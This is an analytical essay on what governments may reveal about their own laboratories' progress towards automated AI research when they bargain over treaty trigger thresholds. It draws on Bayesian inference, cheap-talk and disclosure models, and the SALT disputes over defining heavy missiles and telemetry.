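# What States Reveal About Their Own AI When They Negotiate Thresholds for Automated AI Research

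## What a trigger for automated AI research is, and what talks about it can disclose

AI research automation means that AI systems do AI research and development work that human researchers and engineers used to do. At the modest end, a system suggests hypotheses to a person. At the far end, teams of AI systems pick the questions, design and run the experiments, and analyse the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the far end worries people because AI systems that improve AI software help to produce more capable systems, which can then improve the software again. The paper also notes that evidence for such a loop is limited and that shortages of computing power could dampen it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches possible futures, including a late-2020s world in which AI systems replace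 people in significant portions of this research and governments start to expect very large economic and military effects.

Governments in that position might agree that certain duties begin once automation passes a stated level. They would first have to settle the level by proposing, accepting and refusing numbers in front of a rival. A state whose laboratories are about to pass a proposed level has different reasons to accept or refuse it than a state whose laboratories are years away, so a rival may learn something from the bargaining about how close those laboratories are.

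No public record shows two states bargaining over a threshold of this kind. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither includes enforcement or verification, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building rather than arms control. Few works address the question directly. Most of the evidence comes from formal models of bargaining, older arms treaties and the first few years of AI diplomacy, and all of it must be applied here with some care. For example, the older treaties mostly dealt with weapons that governments owned, whereas private companies do most of the leading AI research.

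### Indicator, threshold and trigger

A trigger is a clause under which agreed duties begin once a stated condition holds. It needs an indicator, which is the thing the parties measure, and a threshold, which is the level of that measure at which the duties begin. The following clause is an invention, but it has the parts that a real one would need:

> If AI systems lead at least 50 per cent of the research tasks that any laboratory in a party's territory completes in a calendar quarter, that party shall notify the other within 30 days, and the laboratory shall not begin a training run larger than its largest to date until the parties have met. An AI system leads a task when it plans and carries out the work, and people only set the goal and review the result.

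Here the indicator is the share of research tasks that AI leads, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the duties are a notice and a temporary cap on training runs. The second sentence of the clause, which excludes tasks in which people approve every step, matters as much as the number. If the parties counted those tasks too, the same laboratory would report a higher share and the duties would begin sooner. A government can therefore change when the duties begin by changing the definition instead of the figure, so a rival has reason to watch what it says about both.

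Triggers based on other indicators are already under discussion. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust between the two countries. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers triggers for relaxing limits on AI development. According to Finke, these have received little attention, and none of the arms control and environmental treaties in the accompanying survey lists specific criteria that would end the treaty entirely.

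Research on automation does not supply the number either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of a metric indicates excessive risk, and notes that Chan and colleagues propose metrics but no clear threshold. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and Washington was asking for seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. When a government proposes a figure that no calculation dictates, observers will naturally look for another explanation, and one obvious explanation is what the government believes about its own laboratories.

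### What the parties could measure

The sample clause uses the share of research work that AI leads. This indicator is the closest to the plain meaning of automation, and companies hold the data for it. To compute it, a laboratory would have to log its tasks, set a rule for deciding which ones AI led, and keep to that rule as the work changed. Chan and colleagues expect the work to change as AI systems take over more of the pipeline. People may move towards checking experiments, and staff may stop counting a task as part of their job once a machine does all of it. Many outputs are also part human and part machine, so companies may need tagging systems to tell which parts came from each.

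Several of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose approximate this share but don't measure it directly. Software could record how researchers divide their time, a survey could ask what part AI played in major decisions such as whether to launch a training run, and a company could keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues give the survey their highest sensitivity rating, because the answers would expose a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. They also warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate the role of AI. Outsiders have much less information. They can roughly count a company's researchers from public sources such as LinkedIn, and use other public sources to estimate how it divides its computing power among activities. The headcount can mislead, because people may become more valuable while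 they remain the bottleneck, so a laboratory could keep hiring as automation advances.

Another possible trigger is the length of research task that AI can complete unaided. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same set, and report the task length at which the system succeeds at a fixed rate, often 50 or 80 per cent. A clause would have to name the rate, since a system that completes half of all eight-hour tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. This measure is the most public of the candidates because anyone with access to a released model can test it, and companies tend to publish strong results for marketing and recruitment, though they may not publish weak ones.

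Test scores are an imperfect guide to real research, where goals are ambiguous, projects overlap and feedback arrives late and messy. Chan and colleagues conclude that scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. But a rival would like to know exactly that closeness, meaning how soon a state's own laboratories will probably reach a given threshold. Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a result from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can handle. METR could say only that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model managed "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a laboratory so far uses only in-house.

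The parties could instead measure the factor by which AI speeds up progress. A factor of two means that a laboratory achieves in six months what would have taken it a year without AI. Nobody observes the year without AI, so every such figure is an estimate. The easiest method is to ask staff how much faster they work. Chan and colleagues rate it as highly feasible but subjective, because novelty can inflate the answers and people used to the tools may understate the gain. Another method tracks how much computation it takes each year to reach a fixed score on a test. If the amount halves, efficiency has doubled. Outsiders can calculate some of this from existing evaluations and training runs, but they cannot tell whether the gain came from AI researchers, better data or scale. Anthropic holds that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development and that the evidence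 has to come from inside companies. The company had such evidence of its own to present, but the attribution problem also supports its view.

Finke observes that an accurate condition is generally harder to verify, and the candidates here roughly fit that pattern. Task length is the easiest to check but the loosest guide to what happens in a laboratory. The speed-up factor is closest to what governments fear, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check. If a rival can already read a measure from public tests, it learns little from the other side's position on it, whereas on a hidden measure that position may be the best evidence it has. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys low in sensitivity, partly because they give competitors little useful intelligence, but the competitors they have in mind are companies. A foreign ministry with no other evidence of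 a country's speed-up might value the same survey much more.

### Positions, explanations and monitoring

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) examine which topics can be safely covered in track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts who do not represent their governments. They define unintended capability disclosure as the spread of information, against a government's intention, about the level of offensive or dual-use AI capability available to its country. (Dual-use systems serve both civilian and military ends; software that writes sophisticated code is one of their examples.) The definition depends on the government's intention, so a figure that a participant deliberately shares to build trust is an unintended disclosure unless the government chose to release it, for instance as a goodwill measure.

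Talks about a trigger can reveal a state's AI capabilities through the position the state takes, the reasons and technical detail it gives for that position, and the monitoring that follows an agreement.

A party's position discloses something even when the party gives no reasons for it. If one party proposes 50 per cent for the sample clause and the other will accept nothing below 90, each has shown where it would like the duties to start. Guest and Williams do not discuss bargaining over figures, but they describe the same kind of inference from stated priorities. If participants keep stressing AI-designed bioweapons, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that capabilities in that field have risen. If listeners learn that a developer has begun red teaming for a dangerous capability (deliberately trying to draw it out of a model), they may conclude that the developer's models could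 plausibly have it.

Yet they also list "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross, among the lower-risk topics, because they think experts can discuss such limits without touching non-public information about anyone's capabilities. That seems right for limits stated in words, but numerical limits are a harder case, because a delegation can base its number on secret information without ever mentioning that information.

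Delegates disclose information in a more familiar way when they explain their positions. Suppose a delegate objects that the sample clause is unworkable because AI agents now split a single project into thousands of small tasks, which makes the share meaningless. The objection may be sound, but it may also reveal that agents already work this way in a laboratory in the delegate's country. Guest and Williams describe a similar real-world problem in safety testing. Some lessons about how to run an evaluation apply only to systems above a certain level of capability, so anyone who shares such a lesson implies that they have such a system.

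The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that negotiators avoid certain details altogether, including how they try to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data. It also advises the US government to work closely with the leading developers so that talks do not accidentally reveal intellectual property or security information. The advice is sensible, but the people best able to spot a revealing detail are also the ones with the most sensitive knowledge, and Guest and Williams mention that developers might be wary of sending their staff to such meetings for this reason.

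Monitoring could disclose far more. According to Daley, inspectors who check a limit on computation might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. But monitoring begins only if the parties reach an agreement, while a rival can learn from positions and explanations from the first session and keeps that knowledge if the talks collapse. Explanations are easier to control than positions because a government can order its delegates not to give any, but it can hardly expect to settle a number if they take no position.

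### What a government knows about its own laboratories

All such inferences depend on the government behind a position knowing what its laboratories can do. For AI, that is doubtful on both sides of the Pacific. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), report that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have laws on incidents, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI models has a budget of about $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, though British developers released only one notable model in 2025, while American developers released 59.

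The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, and has sent officials into laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models. According to Lee and Hedlin, its difficulty is that authority and expertise are held by different institutions. Several ministries and agencies share oversight, some lack the technical capacity, and many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models or records. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says both governments would need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

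The companies may not have the figure either. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking their proposed metrics and that governments develop confidential ways to collect some of them, which suggests that the numbers are not already available. So a rival who assumes that Washington knows its own laboratories may treat an American proposal of 50 per cent as evidence about those laboratories, when it actually reflects one company's briefing, a compromise between departments or a guess. A Chinese counter-proposal might be better evidence of which agency drafted it than of what Chinese laboratories are doing. Strictly speaking, such a misreading discloses nothing, but the rival may still act on it.

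The ignorance is unlikely to last through serious talks. To bargain competently over the sample clause, a government would have to ask its laboratories what share of their research AI leads, and how soon that share will reach 50 per cent. The answers would make its next proposal better informed, so the other side could learn more from studying it.

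## How a rival reads capability from a proposal, an acceptance or a refusal

Suppose country A has asked its laboratories how soon AI will lead half of their research, and its delegation then proposes a figure for the sample clause. Analysts in country B have not seen what the laboratories reported, but they can estimate how likely A would be to propose this figure if its laboratories were close to 50 per cent, and how likely if they were not. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update their estimate of how likely it is that A's laboratories are close.

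A is "near" if its laboratories will probably reach 50 per cent within a year, and "far" if they probably won't. Before the talks, B's analysts put the chance that A is near at 0.3. They think a near A would propose a high threshold, say 75 or more, with probability 0.8, because it wants its laboratories to carry on without new duties, and that a far A would do so with probability 0.4. A then proposes 80. All the figures in this example are invented.

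- The chance that A is near and proposes a high figure is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- The chance that A is far and proposes a high figure is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.
- The chance of a high proposal is therefore 0.52, and the chance that A is near, given that it made one, is 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46.

If A had proposed a low figure, the same steps would give 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125.

After the high proposal, B's analysts are more worried, but they still think A is more likely to be far than near. Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the result, so 0.4 and 0.2 would have given the same 0.46 as 0.8 and 0.4.

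A high proposal has a 52 per cent chance and a low one 48 per cent, and B's resulting beliefs, weighted by those chances, average 0.3, which was its starting estimate. So A cannot lower B's estimate on average by changing how it makes proposals, as long as B's analysts know how A behaves. A can mislead them only if they are wrong about that, which they may well be, since they have no past threshold talks from which to estimate the 0.8 or the 0.4.

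### Which way a high number points

The example assumes that a near state wants a high threshold, to stay free of the duties for longer. But a near state might want a low one. Its government may have seen AI systems doing research that the staff can no longer follow, and may want the duties to begin soon for both sides. A far state that has seen nothing of the kind might then ask for a high threshold, to give itself room to catch up. If B's analysts believe this account, they should swap the two probabilities, and the same proposal of 80 would reassure them.

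| Chance that a near state proposes a high threshold | Chance that a far state does | Belief that A is near after a high proposal | Belief after a low proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bottom row shows pooling. Near and far states propose high thresholds equally often, so B learns nothing from the proposal and its belief stays at 0.3. Governments can pool on purpose, but it can also happen without a plan. If B's analysts think the "stay free" and "alarmed" accounts are equally likely, they have to average the two, which gives 0.6 for both near and far states. They can't tell from the proposed threshold whether A is near or far because they don't know what A wants.

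This protection is fragile because B may learn what A wants from other sources. If A's ministers have spent a year giving speeches at home about the dangers of runaway research, the "alarmed" account becomes more plausible, and a low proposal starts to look like evidence that A is near.

### Repeated offers as a search

Negotiators rarely stop at one proposal. Suppose that A refuses any threshold that it expects its laboratories to pass within a year and accepts any other, and that B knows this. B proposes 25 on a 100-point scale, then 50, and A refuses both. B then proposes 75 and A accepts. B can conclude that A expects its laboratories to score between 50 and 75 a year from now, although A never named a figure.

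B could have got the same answer with two offers instead of three by opening with 50 and then offering 75. If each offer falls in the middle of the remaining range, each reply halves that range, so seven replies narrow 100 points to less than one. Real talks have room for far more than seven exchanges.

B's offers also reveal information about B. A might accept any of them, so B has to be willing to live with each one. If B follows the same rule as A, its offer of 25 shows A, even before A answers, that B doesn't expect its own laboratories to pass 25 within a year. A state whose laboratories are far behind can start with low offers and work up at little risk, but a state whose laboratories are already close to a low threshold cannot sincerely offer it.

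A can also easily break the rule. Suppose it adds a margin of up to 20 points, for safety or to look stronger than it is. Refusing 50 then shows only that A expects to be above 30, and B's range grows from 25 points to 45. A loses little by refusing if it expects a better offer later. Accepting is harder to fake, because if A accepts 75 while expecting to reach 80, it will face the duties within the year, at least if it means to comply. B should therefore trust the upper limit of 75, set by an acceptance, more than the lower limit of 50, set by a refusal. If A would refuse everything below 90 whatever its laboratories had reported, B learns nothing from those refusals.

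Economists have studied repeated offers since the 1980s, mostly with models in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize that shrinks after every round without a deal. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, reviewed this work for political scientists. In the basic version, both players know everything, so they agree at once without signaling. When one player has private information and the other makes the offers, as in the search above, the models give a single prediction. When both have private information, the models usually allow many outcomes, including some in which a player signals how much it values the prize by delaying a serious offer. Both sides would have private information in talks about automation, so the models give B's analysts no single rule for interpreting a slow reply.

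*The Scope of Demands*, a chapter of Robert Trager's book *Diplomacy* (2017), objects that the results of such models depend on the prize shrinking with delay, while real diplomats mostly fear delay because of what other governments may do in the meantime. AI talks might fit the models somewhat better than most diplomacy does, because a threshold of 50 per cent is less useful as an early warning if the laboratories reach 45 per cent during the talks.

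### Incentives to misrepresent

If B interprets A's numbers this way, A has a reason to choose them for their effect on B. The political scientist James Fearon set out this problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). As Trager summarises it, even a leader who would give way if pressed would rather not have to, so diplomats overstate how firmly their state will resist. In Fearon's model, the other side learns nothing from the size of a demand that a state can make without penalty. In negotiations over the sample clause, if saying "we cannot go below 90" tends to win better terms, governments in every position will say it.

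Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct cost. In Trager's example, a message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal. A message that is free to send but leads somebody to take $100 from the sender is still cheap talk, because the loss comes from the other player's reaction. Every cheap-talk model has a "babbling" outcome in which nobody listens and so nobody has a reason to be accurate.

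Cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides share some interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it becomes more precise as the speaker's and listener's interests converge. It conveys nothing when their interests are completely opposed. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) illustrates this with a job applicant who claims to have flying experience. The employer can partly trust the claim if the job is to fly the plane, because an applicant who lies may crash it. Two governments that both fear losing control of automated research share an interest of this kind, although each would also like the other's laboratories to stop first. They might be able to tell each other roughly how close they are, though probably not to within five points.

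A formal proposal also carries some risk for the state that makes it, because the other side can accept it. A near state that proposes 25 to look harmless may end up bound to that number by treaty.

Trager has spent much of his career studying cases in which private statements do convey information. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had spent nothing and made no public promise, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. In Trager's account, Germany risked a breach with Russia by answering this way, and would not have taken that risk if it had been indifferent to Austria's fate.

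Trager argued in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013), and developed the argument in the book, that a large demand can convey information in a similar way. A government that demands a great deal gives up the chance of a compromise that the other side would have been more likely to accept, and it would not do so unless the difference between the two outcomes mattered to it. This holds only if both sides gain something from a peaceful settlement and the other side might still refuse the large demand even when it believes the threat behind it.

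*The Scope of Demands* gives an example from February 1991, when Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days and the United States insisted on seven, too few for the Iraqi army to take its equipment with it. Iraq was very unlikely to agree, so by insisting the United States gave up a withdrawal it could probably have had. Iraqi leaders could conclude that weakening their army mattered enough to Washington to fight for. Observers can learn from a refusal too. In 1859 Austria privately rejected a proposal that it and Piedmont-Sardinia both pull back, and the British ambassador wrote that he had "not the smallest hope" of an Austrian compromise.

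If A could have had 60 but holds out for 90, B may likewise conclude that the band between 60 and 90 matters to A. B needs a further inference to learn anything about A's laboratories, because there are several possible reasons for holding out. The laboratories may be about to enter that band, companies may have lobbied against any early duty, or the government may dislike treaties in general. Trager's models are about resolve, meaning how much a state will risk for an outcome. Marcus Holmes, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), points out that resolve differs even from intention, and cites a definition by Joshua Kertzer that also distinguishes it from capability.

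Concessions are also hard to interpret. When A moves from 90 to 70, B may suspect that A would concede more. In Trager's model, B is right to think so only if A believed that B was unlikely to accept 90. If B had seemed ready to accept 90, even a weak A would have held out for it, so an A that offers a compromise must need what it still asks for. In his reply to the reviewers, Trager adds that in some settings all concessions will be a sign of weakness if everyone believes they are.

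Governments may have reason to look weaker than they are. In Trager's model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a highly resolved state sometimes behaves like an unresolved one because a clear signal would give its adversary time to prepare. A state close to automating AI research has a similar motive to appear far from it if it expects its rival to respond with spies, export controls or a crash programme. A state far from automation may pretend to be close for prestige or bargaining power. Trager concludes that diplomacy is informative when the incentives to overstate and understate are roughly balanced, but nobody has measured either incentive for automated AI research.

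Concern for reputation may limit bluffing. In a model by Anne Sartori, which Trager describes, a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed later, so states save their bluffs for issues that are important but not worth a war. A company could expose its government's bluff about how close it is to automated AI research by releasing a model far better or worse than the government implied. But a state might consider a threshold treaty important enough to risk being caught.

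### Reading silence

Declining to give any number may not protect a delegation. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it, but may also keep quiet. They found that buyers will treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

The same reasoning applies to laboratories. Suppose AI leads 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the research in A's laboratories, and B thinks these figures equally likely. A wants B to believe the figure is low, and can prove the true figure by opening its records. If A said nothing, B would guess the average, which is 50, so A would do better to prove a figure of 20. Once B expects this, silence means 40, 60 or 80, with an average of 60, so A would also prove a figure of 40. The average then rises to 70, so A would prove a figure of 60 as well. The only figure A gains nothing by proving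 is 80, so B interprets silence as 80.

The result holds only if A has the figure, B knows that A has it, and proving it has no downside for A. Threshold talks would probably meet none of these conditions. Opening a laboratory's records could expose much more than one percentage, and a government may have no figure to disclose, as Lee and Hedlin's account of weak reporting rules suggests.

The second of these problems changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A has no figure. An A at 20 or 40 still discloses its figure, but an A at 60 or 80 can now stay silent and be mistaken for a government that doesn't know. If A says nothing, B's best guess is now about 57 instead of 80. The possibility that a government doesn't know its own figure therefore gives a near state some cover, which it loses as governments get better at collecting data from their laboratories.

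B must also know whether A wants to seem more or less advanced than it is. If A wants to seem more advanced, it would prove a high figure such as 80 if it could, so its silence would suggest that it is behind.

### What British officials inferred from diplomacy

These models show what a rational observer could infer. To find out what officials actually infer, Trager (2017) used the Confidential Print, a collection of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. He describes his study, *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, as the first systematic one of how governments draw inferences from many kinds of source across many situations.

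*The Inference Dataset* (2017) records conclusions that British officials reached between 1855 and July 1914 about the security-related behaviour and intentions of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia. Trager took them from letters, dispatches, memoranda, speeches and other documents in three published collections. Each observation pairs one cause with one conclusion, so he counted two observations when an official gave two grounds for the same conclusion, and three when one event led to conclusions about three countries. When officials repeated an identical inference, he counted it once and noted the number of repeats.

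*Demands, Offers, and Assurances Dataset* (Trager, 2017) describes a second dataset. For it, Trager collected the security-related demands, offers and assurances that the other European powers made to one another or to Britain between 1900 and the outbreak of war in 1914. He counted a proposal as a demand if it was known to go against the wishes of the receiving state, and otherwise as an offer. He also graded the certainty of each resulting inference from 1 to 3, with a 1 for words such as "might" or "possibly".

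Trager reports in his review that about half of the inferences in the sixty-year record came from diplomatic encounters. Sartori, who also reviewed the book for the roundtable, adds that far more of them came from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons programmes or calculations of relative power. She also reports that, consistent with the theory, threats from a weaker adversary conveyed more information because the weaker side risked more by making them.

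There is good evidence that officials draw conclusions from what other governments say and ask for, even in private. There is less reason to apply the figure of one half to AI. Sartori warns that diplomats write to persuade their superiors and to look good, that they may not know why they reached a conclusion, and that a foreign ministry will naturally write more about diplomacy than an army would. Todd Hall, another reviewer, notes that the European diplomats of the period were experienced and shared an understanding of how diplomacy worked. American and Chinese officials discussing research automation may not share one. The figure also measures how often British officials drew a conclusion from diplomacy, not how often they were right.

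What a rival infers also depends on who in its government is judging. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that political leaders give more weight to vivid, personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. In these talks, a minister might remember how sharply the other side rejected a 50 per cent threshold, while an intelligence agency might prefer to count the other side's chips.

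### Stressed risks and adopted safeguards

Rivals can apply the same reasoning beyond the number, to the dangers that delegates emphasise. Guest and Williams apply it to participants who stress bioweapons and to those who dwell on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The duties in a clause could prompt similar guesses. A party that wants notice within seven days instead of 30 appears to think that a lot could happen in a month.

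Emphasis is weak evidence, though, because talking about a danger is easy and people have many reasons to do it. Suppose B's analysts think that A would stress runaway research with probability 0.5 if it is near and 0.4 if it is far. Hearing A stress it raises their estimate of the probability that A is near only from 0.3 to about 0.35.

A new safeguard can be much stronger evidence. Guest and Williams observe that if a developer suddenly steps up its precautions, others may infer that it now considers its systems far more dangerous. Safeguards cost money and slow down work, so a laboratory with modest systems has less reason to adopt them. If a near A's laboratories would cut their research agents off from the internet with probability 0.6, and a far A's with probability 0.1, then learning of the change raises B's belief that A is near from 0.3 to 0.72. The inference can still be wrong,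 since a laboratory might take the same step after a theft, to satisfy a regulator or because a competitor did.

Talks reveal such a change only if outsiders could not otherwise have seen it. Guest and Williams take examples that would be hard to observe from an early version of Anthropic's safety policy: tighter security around model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), splitting up sensitive information within the company, and controls on how staff use the models. Delegates could easily mention measures like these while explaining why a proposed duty is practical.

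B's analysts can count A's proposal and its safeguards as separate evidence only if, once they have allowed for whether A is near or far, knowing that one event happened would not change their estimate of the chance of the other. If that holds, and A proposes a high threshold while its laboratories also cut their agents off from the internet, the figures used so far raise the belief that A is near from 0.3 to about 0.84. But a single laboratory incident may have led to the isolation and also persuaded the government to hold out for more time. In that case the proposal may add little or nothing to the evidence from the safeguard, and the belief should stay close to 0.72.

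## The heavy missile and telemetry disputes in the SALT talks, 1969 to 1979

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A second round produced the SALT II treaty of June 1979, which the US Senate never approved. Two disputes over definitions ran through the talks. The American government has since released many of its secret messages about them, so researchers can compare what officials concluded at the time with what later turned out to be true. Internal Soviet discussions are much harder to obtain, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, so Soviet motives remain partly guesswork.

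### The missile that Moscow would not define

The Interim Agreement limited launchers because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, American satellites could reliably see launchers but not the missiles themselves. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, was a particular worry in Washington, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). If the Soviet Union could put missiles of that class into silos built for smaller ones, it could make its force much more powerful without adding launchers.

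Article II of the agreement, as published by FAS, bars both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The agreement defines neither word. The American delegation wanted a size limit to separate them, but the Soviet delegation would not agree to one. In a backchannel message that the National Archives declassified in 2011, an American official urgently asked for more precise wording and suggested a ban on replacing light missiles with new ones "significantly larger" than the largest light missile either side already had.

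The idea survived only as a unilateral statement. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, told Henry Kissinger, who was in Moscow for the summit, that the delegation would make the statement. In it, the delegation regretted the Soviet refusal and said the United States would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service in either country. The delegation also said it expected the Soviet Union to take this into account, but a unilateral statement could not oblige the Soviets to do so.

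The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, thought the whole question was unnecessary, or claimed to think so. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes a transcript in which he insists "very irritably" on 23 May that "You cannot put large missiles into small holes". The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos significantly, and an accompanying understanding set the limit at 10 to 15 per cent.

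That rule allowed more growth than it appears to. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows with its depth and with the square of its diameter. A silo that is 15 per cent wider holds 32 per cent more (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), and one that is also 15 per cent deeper holds 52 per cent more. Soviet designers could also build a missile that filled more of the silo.

The Soviet Union first flight-tested a much larger missile, the SS-19, in 1973. It later deployed the SS-19 in rebuilt silos that had held the SS-11, its main light missile in 1972. By the figures Moscow declared in 1991, the SS-19 had a throw-weight (roughly the weight a missile can deliver towards its targets) of 4,350 kilograms, compared with 1,200 for the SS-11. The SS-19 would have counted as heavy under the American statement, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that statement, so deploying the missile broke no agreed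 definition.

### What the refusal showed

A government developing a larger replacement for the SS-11 had an obvious reason to avoid a definition that would forbid it. Critics of the agreement drew this conclusion. In June 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the undefined terms in SALT I reflected Soviet strategic interests and were not accidental. By then, however, the SS-19 was known. In his May 1972 message, Smith treated the refusal as a drafting problem. He supplied an American definition and didn't speculate about a new missile. He and his colleagues may have suspected more than he wrote, but the message is not evidence that the refusal revealed the programme to them.

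Some histories of American intelligence describe a more direct source, radio-telephone calls from Soviet leaders' cars that American listening posts in Moscow picked up. In one call, from around the time of the signing, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, reportedly assured Brezhnev that a new missile would fit into enlarged SS-11 silos. This account comes from later retellings and deserves less weight than the diplomatic messages. If it is right, the United States learned about the missile by eavesdropping, and the refusal in the talks was at most a reason to listen more carefully.

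The refusal may have had other motives. Coe and Vaynman show that for much of the Cold War the Soviet Union turned down almost any arrangement that would expose its forces. It rejected Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual surveillance flights as spying, and in the test ban talks it objected that mandatory inspections would amount to espionage. A delegation with that outlook might refuse to discuss the size of its missiles whatever its designers were working on. Military planners might also want to keep their options open without having a particular missile in mind.

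Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Take an American analyst in 1972 who thought it equally likely that the Soviet Union was or was not developing a larger light missile. If it would certainly refuse a definition in the first case, and would refuse with probability 0.8 in the second, the refusal should have raised the analyst's estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.56. (These figures are invented.)

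The Soviet Union's positions on silos and missiles might have been more informative together. It accepted a limit on the size of silos but refused one on the size of missiles, whereas a government that simply disliked limits would probably have resisted both. A state planning to put bigger missiles in silos of nearly the same size would be expected to act this way. But this also has an innocent explanation, because satellites could check the size of a silo much more easily than the size of the missile inside. The SALT record therefore gives only modest support to the idea that a refusal can reveal a programme. The Soviet refusal did protect a real programme, but an observer could not have inferred that programme from the refusal alone.

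### Defining "heavy" by a missile already in service

Seven years later the negotiators agreed on a definition. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, counts an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed on the date of signature. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that release and aim them, and any decoys.

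The definition is circular on its own, because it relies on knowing which missiles are light. The parties resolved this by recording that the SS-19 was the heaviest light missile on both measures. They never stated its weight, so the Soviet Union did not have to publish it and the United States did not have to disclose its own estimate, which could have shown how accurately it could measure Soviet missiles from a distance.

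The treaty uses the same method elsewhere. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. The maximum was six for the SS-19, ten for the heavy SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III, which the United States had deployed with no more than three. The negotiators also replaced the vague rule on silo dimensions with a 32 per cent cap on growth in volume, which is how much a silo's volume grows if it is made 15 per cent wider but no deeper.

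Defining a threshold by something in service has a drawback, because the benchmark changes during the talks. The American statement of 1972 and the treaty of 1979 use much the same formula, but the largest light missile was the SS-11 when the United States first proposed the formula and the SS-19 when both sides accepted it. To get any definition at all, the United States had to agree to classify the SS-19, which it had hoped to prevent, as light.

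A threshold for automated AI research could use the same device. The duties might begin when a laboratory's in-house system outperforms, on an agreed set of research tasks, the best model that companies in either country had released by the date of signature. Nobody would have to propose a percentage, and the laboratories could keep their unreleased systems out of the discussion. A party's willingness to sign could still reveal something, since a government whose laboratories already had a better in-house system would know that the duties would begin at once. Because AI models improve within months, the benchmark could rise considerably during a year of negotiation. A company that disliked the duties could also raise it on purpose by releasing a stronger model just before the signing.

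### Which test data the United States needed

Limits on weight are of little use if the other side cannot check them. Much of the evidence about Soviet missiles came from telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sent to Soviet engineers during a test flight, with data such as acceleration and fuel use. The United States tried to intercept these signals from ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites, and analysts used them to estimate the missile's weight and performance. If the Soviet Union encrypted the signals, the analysts lost that evidence.

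The United States wanted SALT II to limit encryption, but its position was vague. The usual explanation is that intelligence officials did not want to hand over a list of the signals that had to stay readable. Soviet engineers could have learned from such a list which signals American stations could pick up and understand, and which ones the Soviet Union could hide without causing a complaint.

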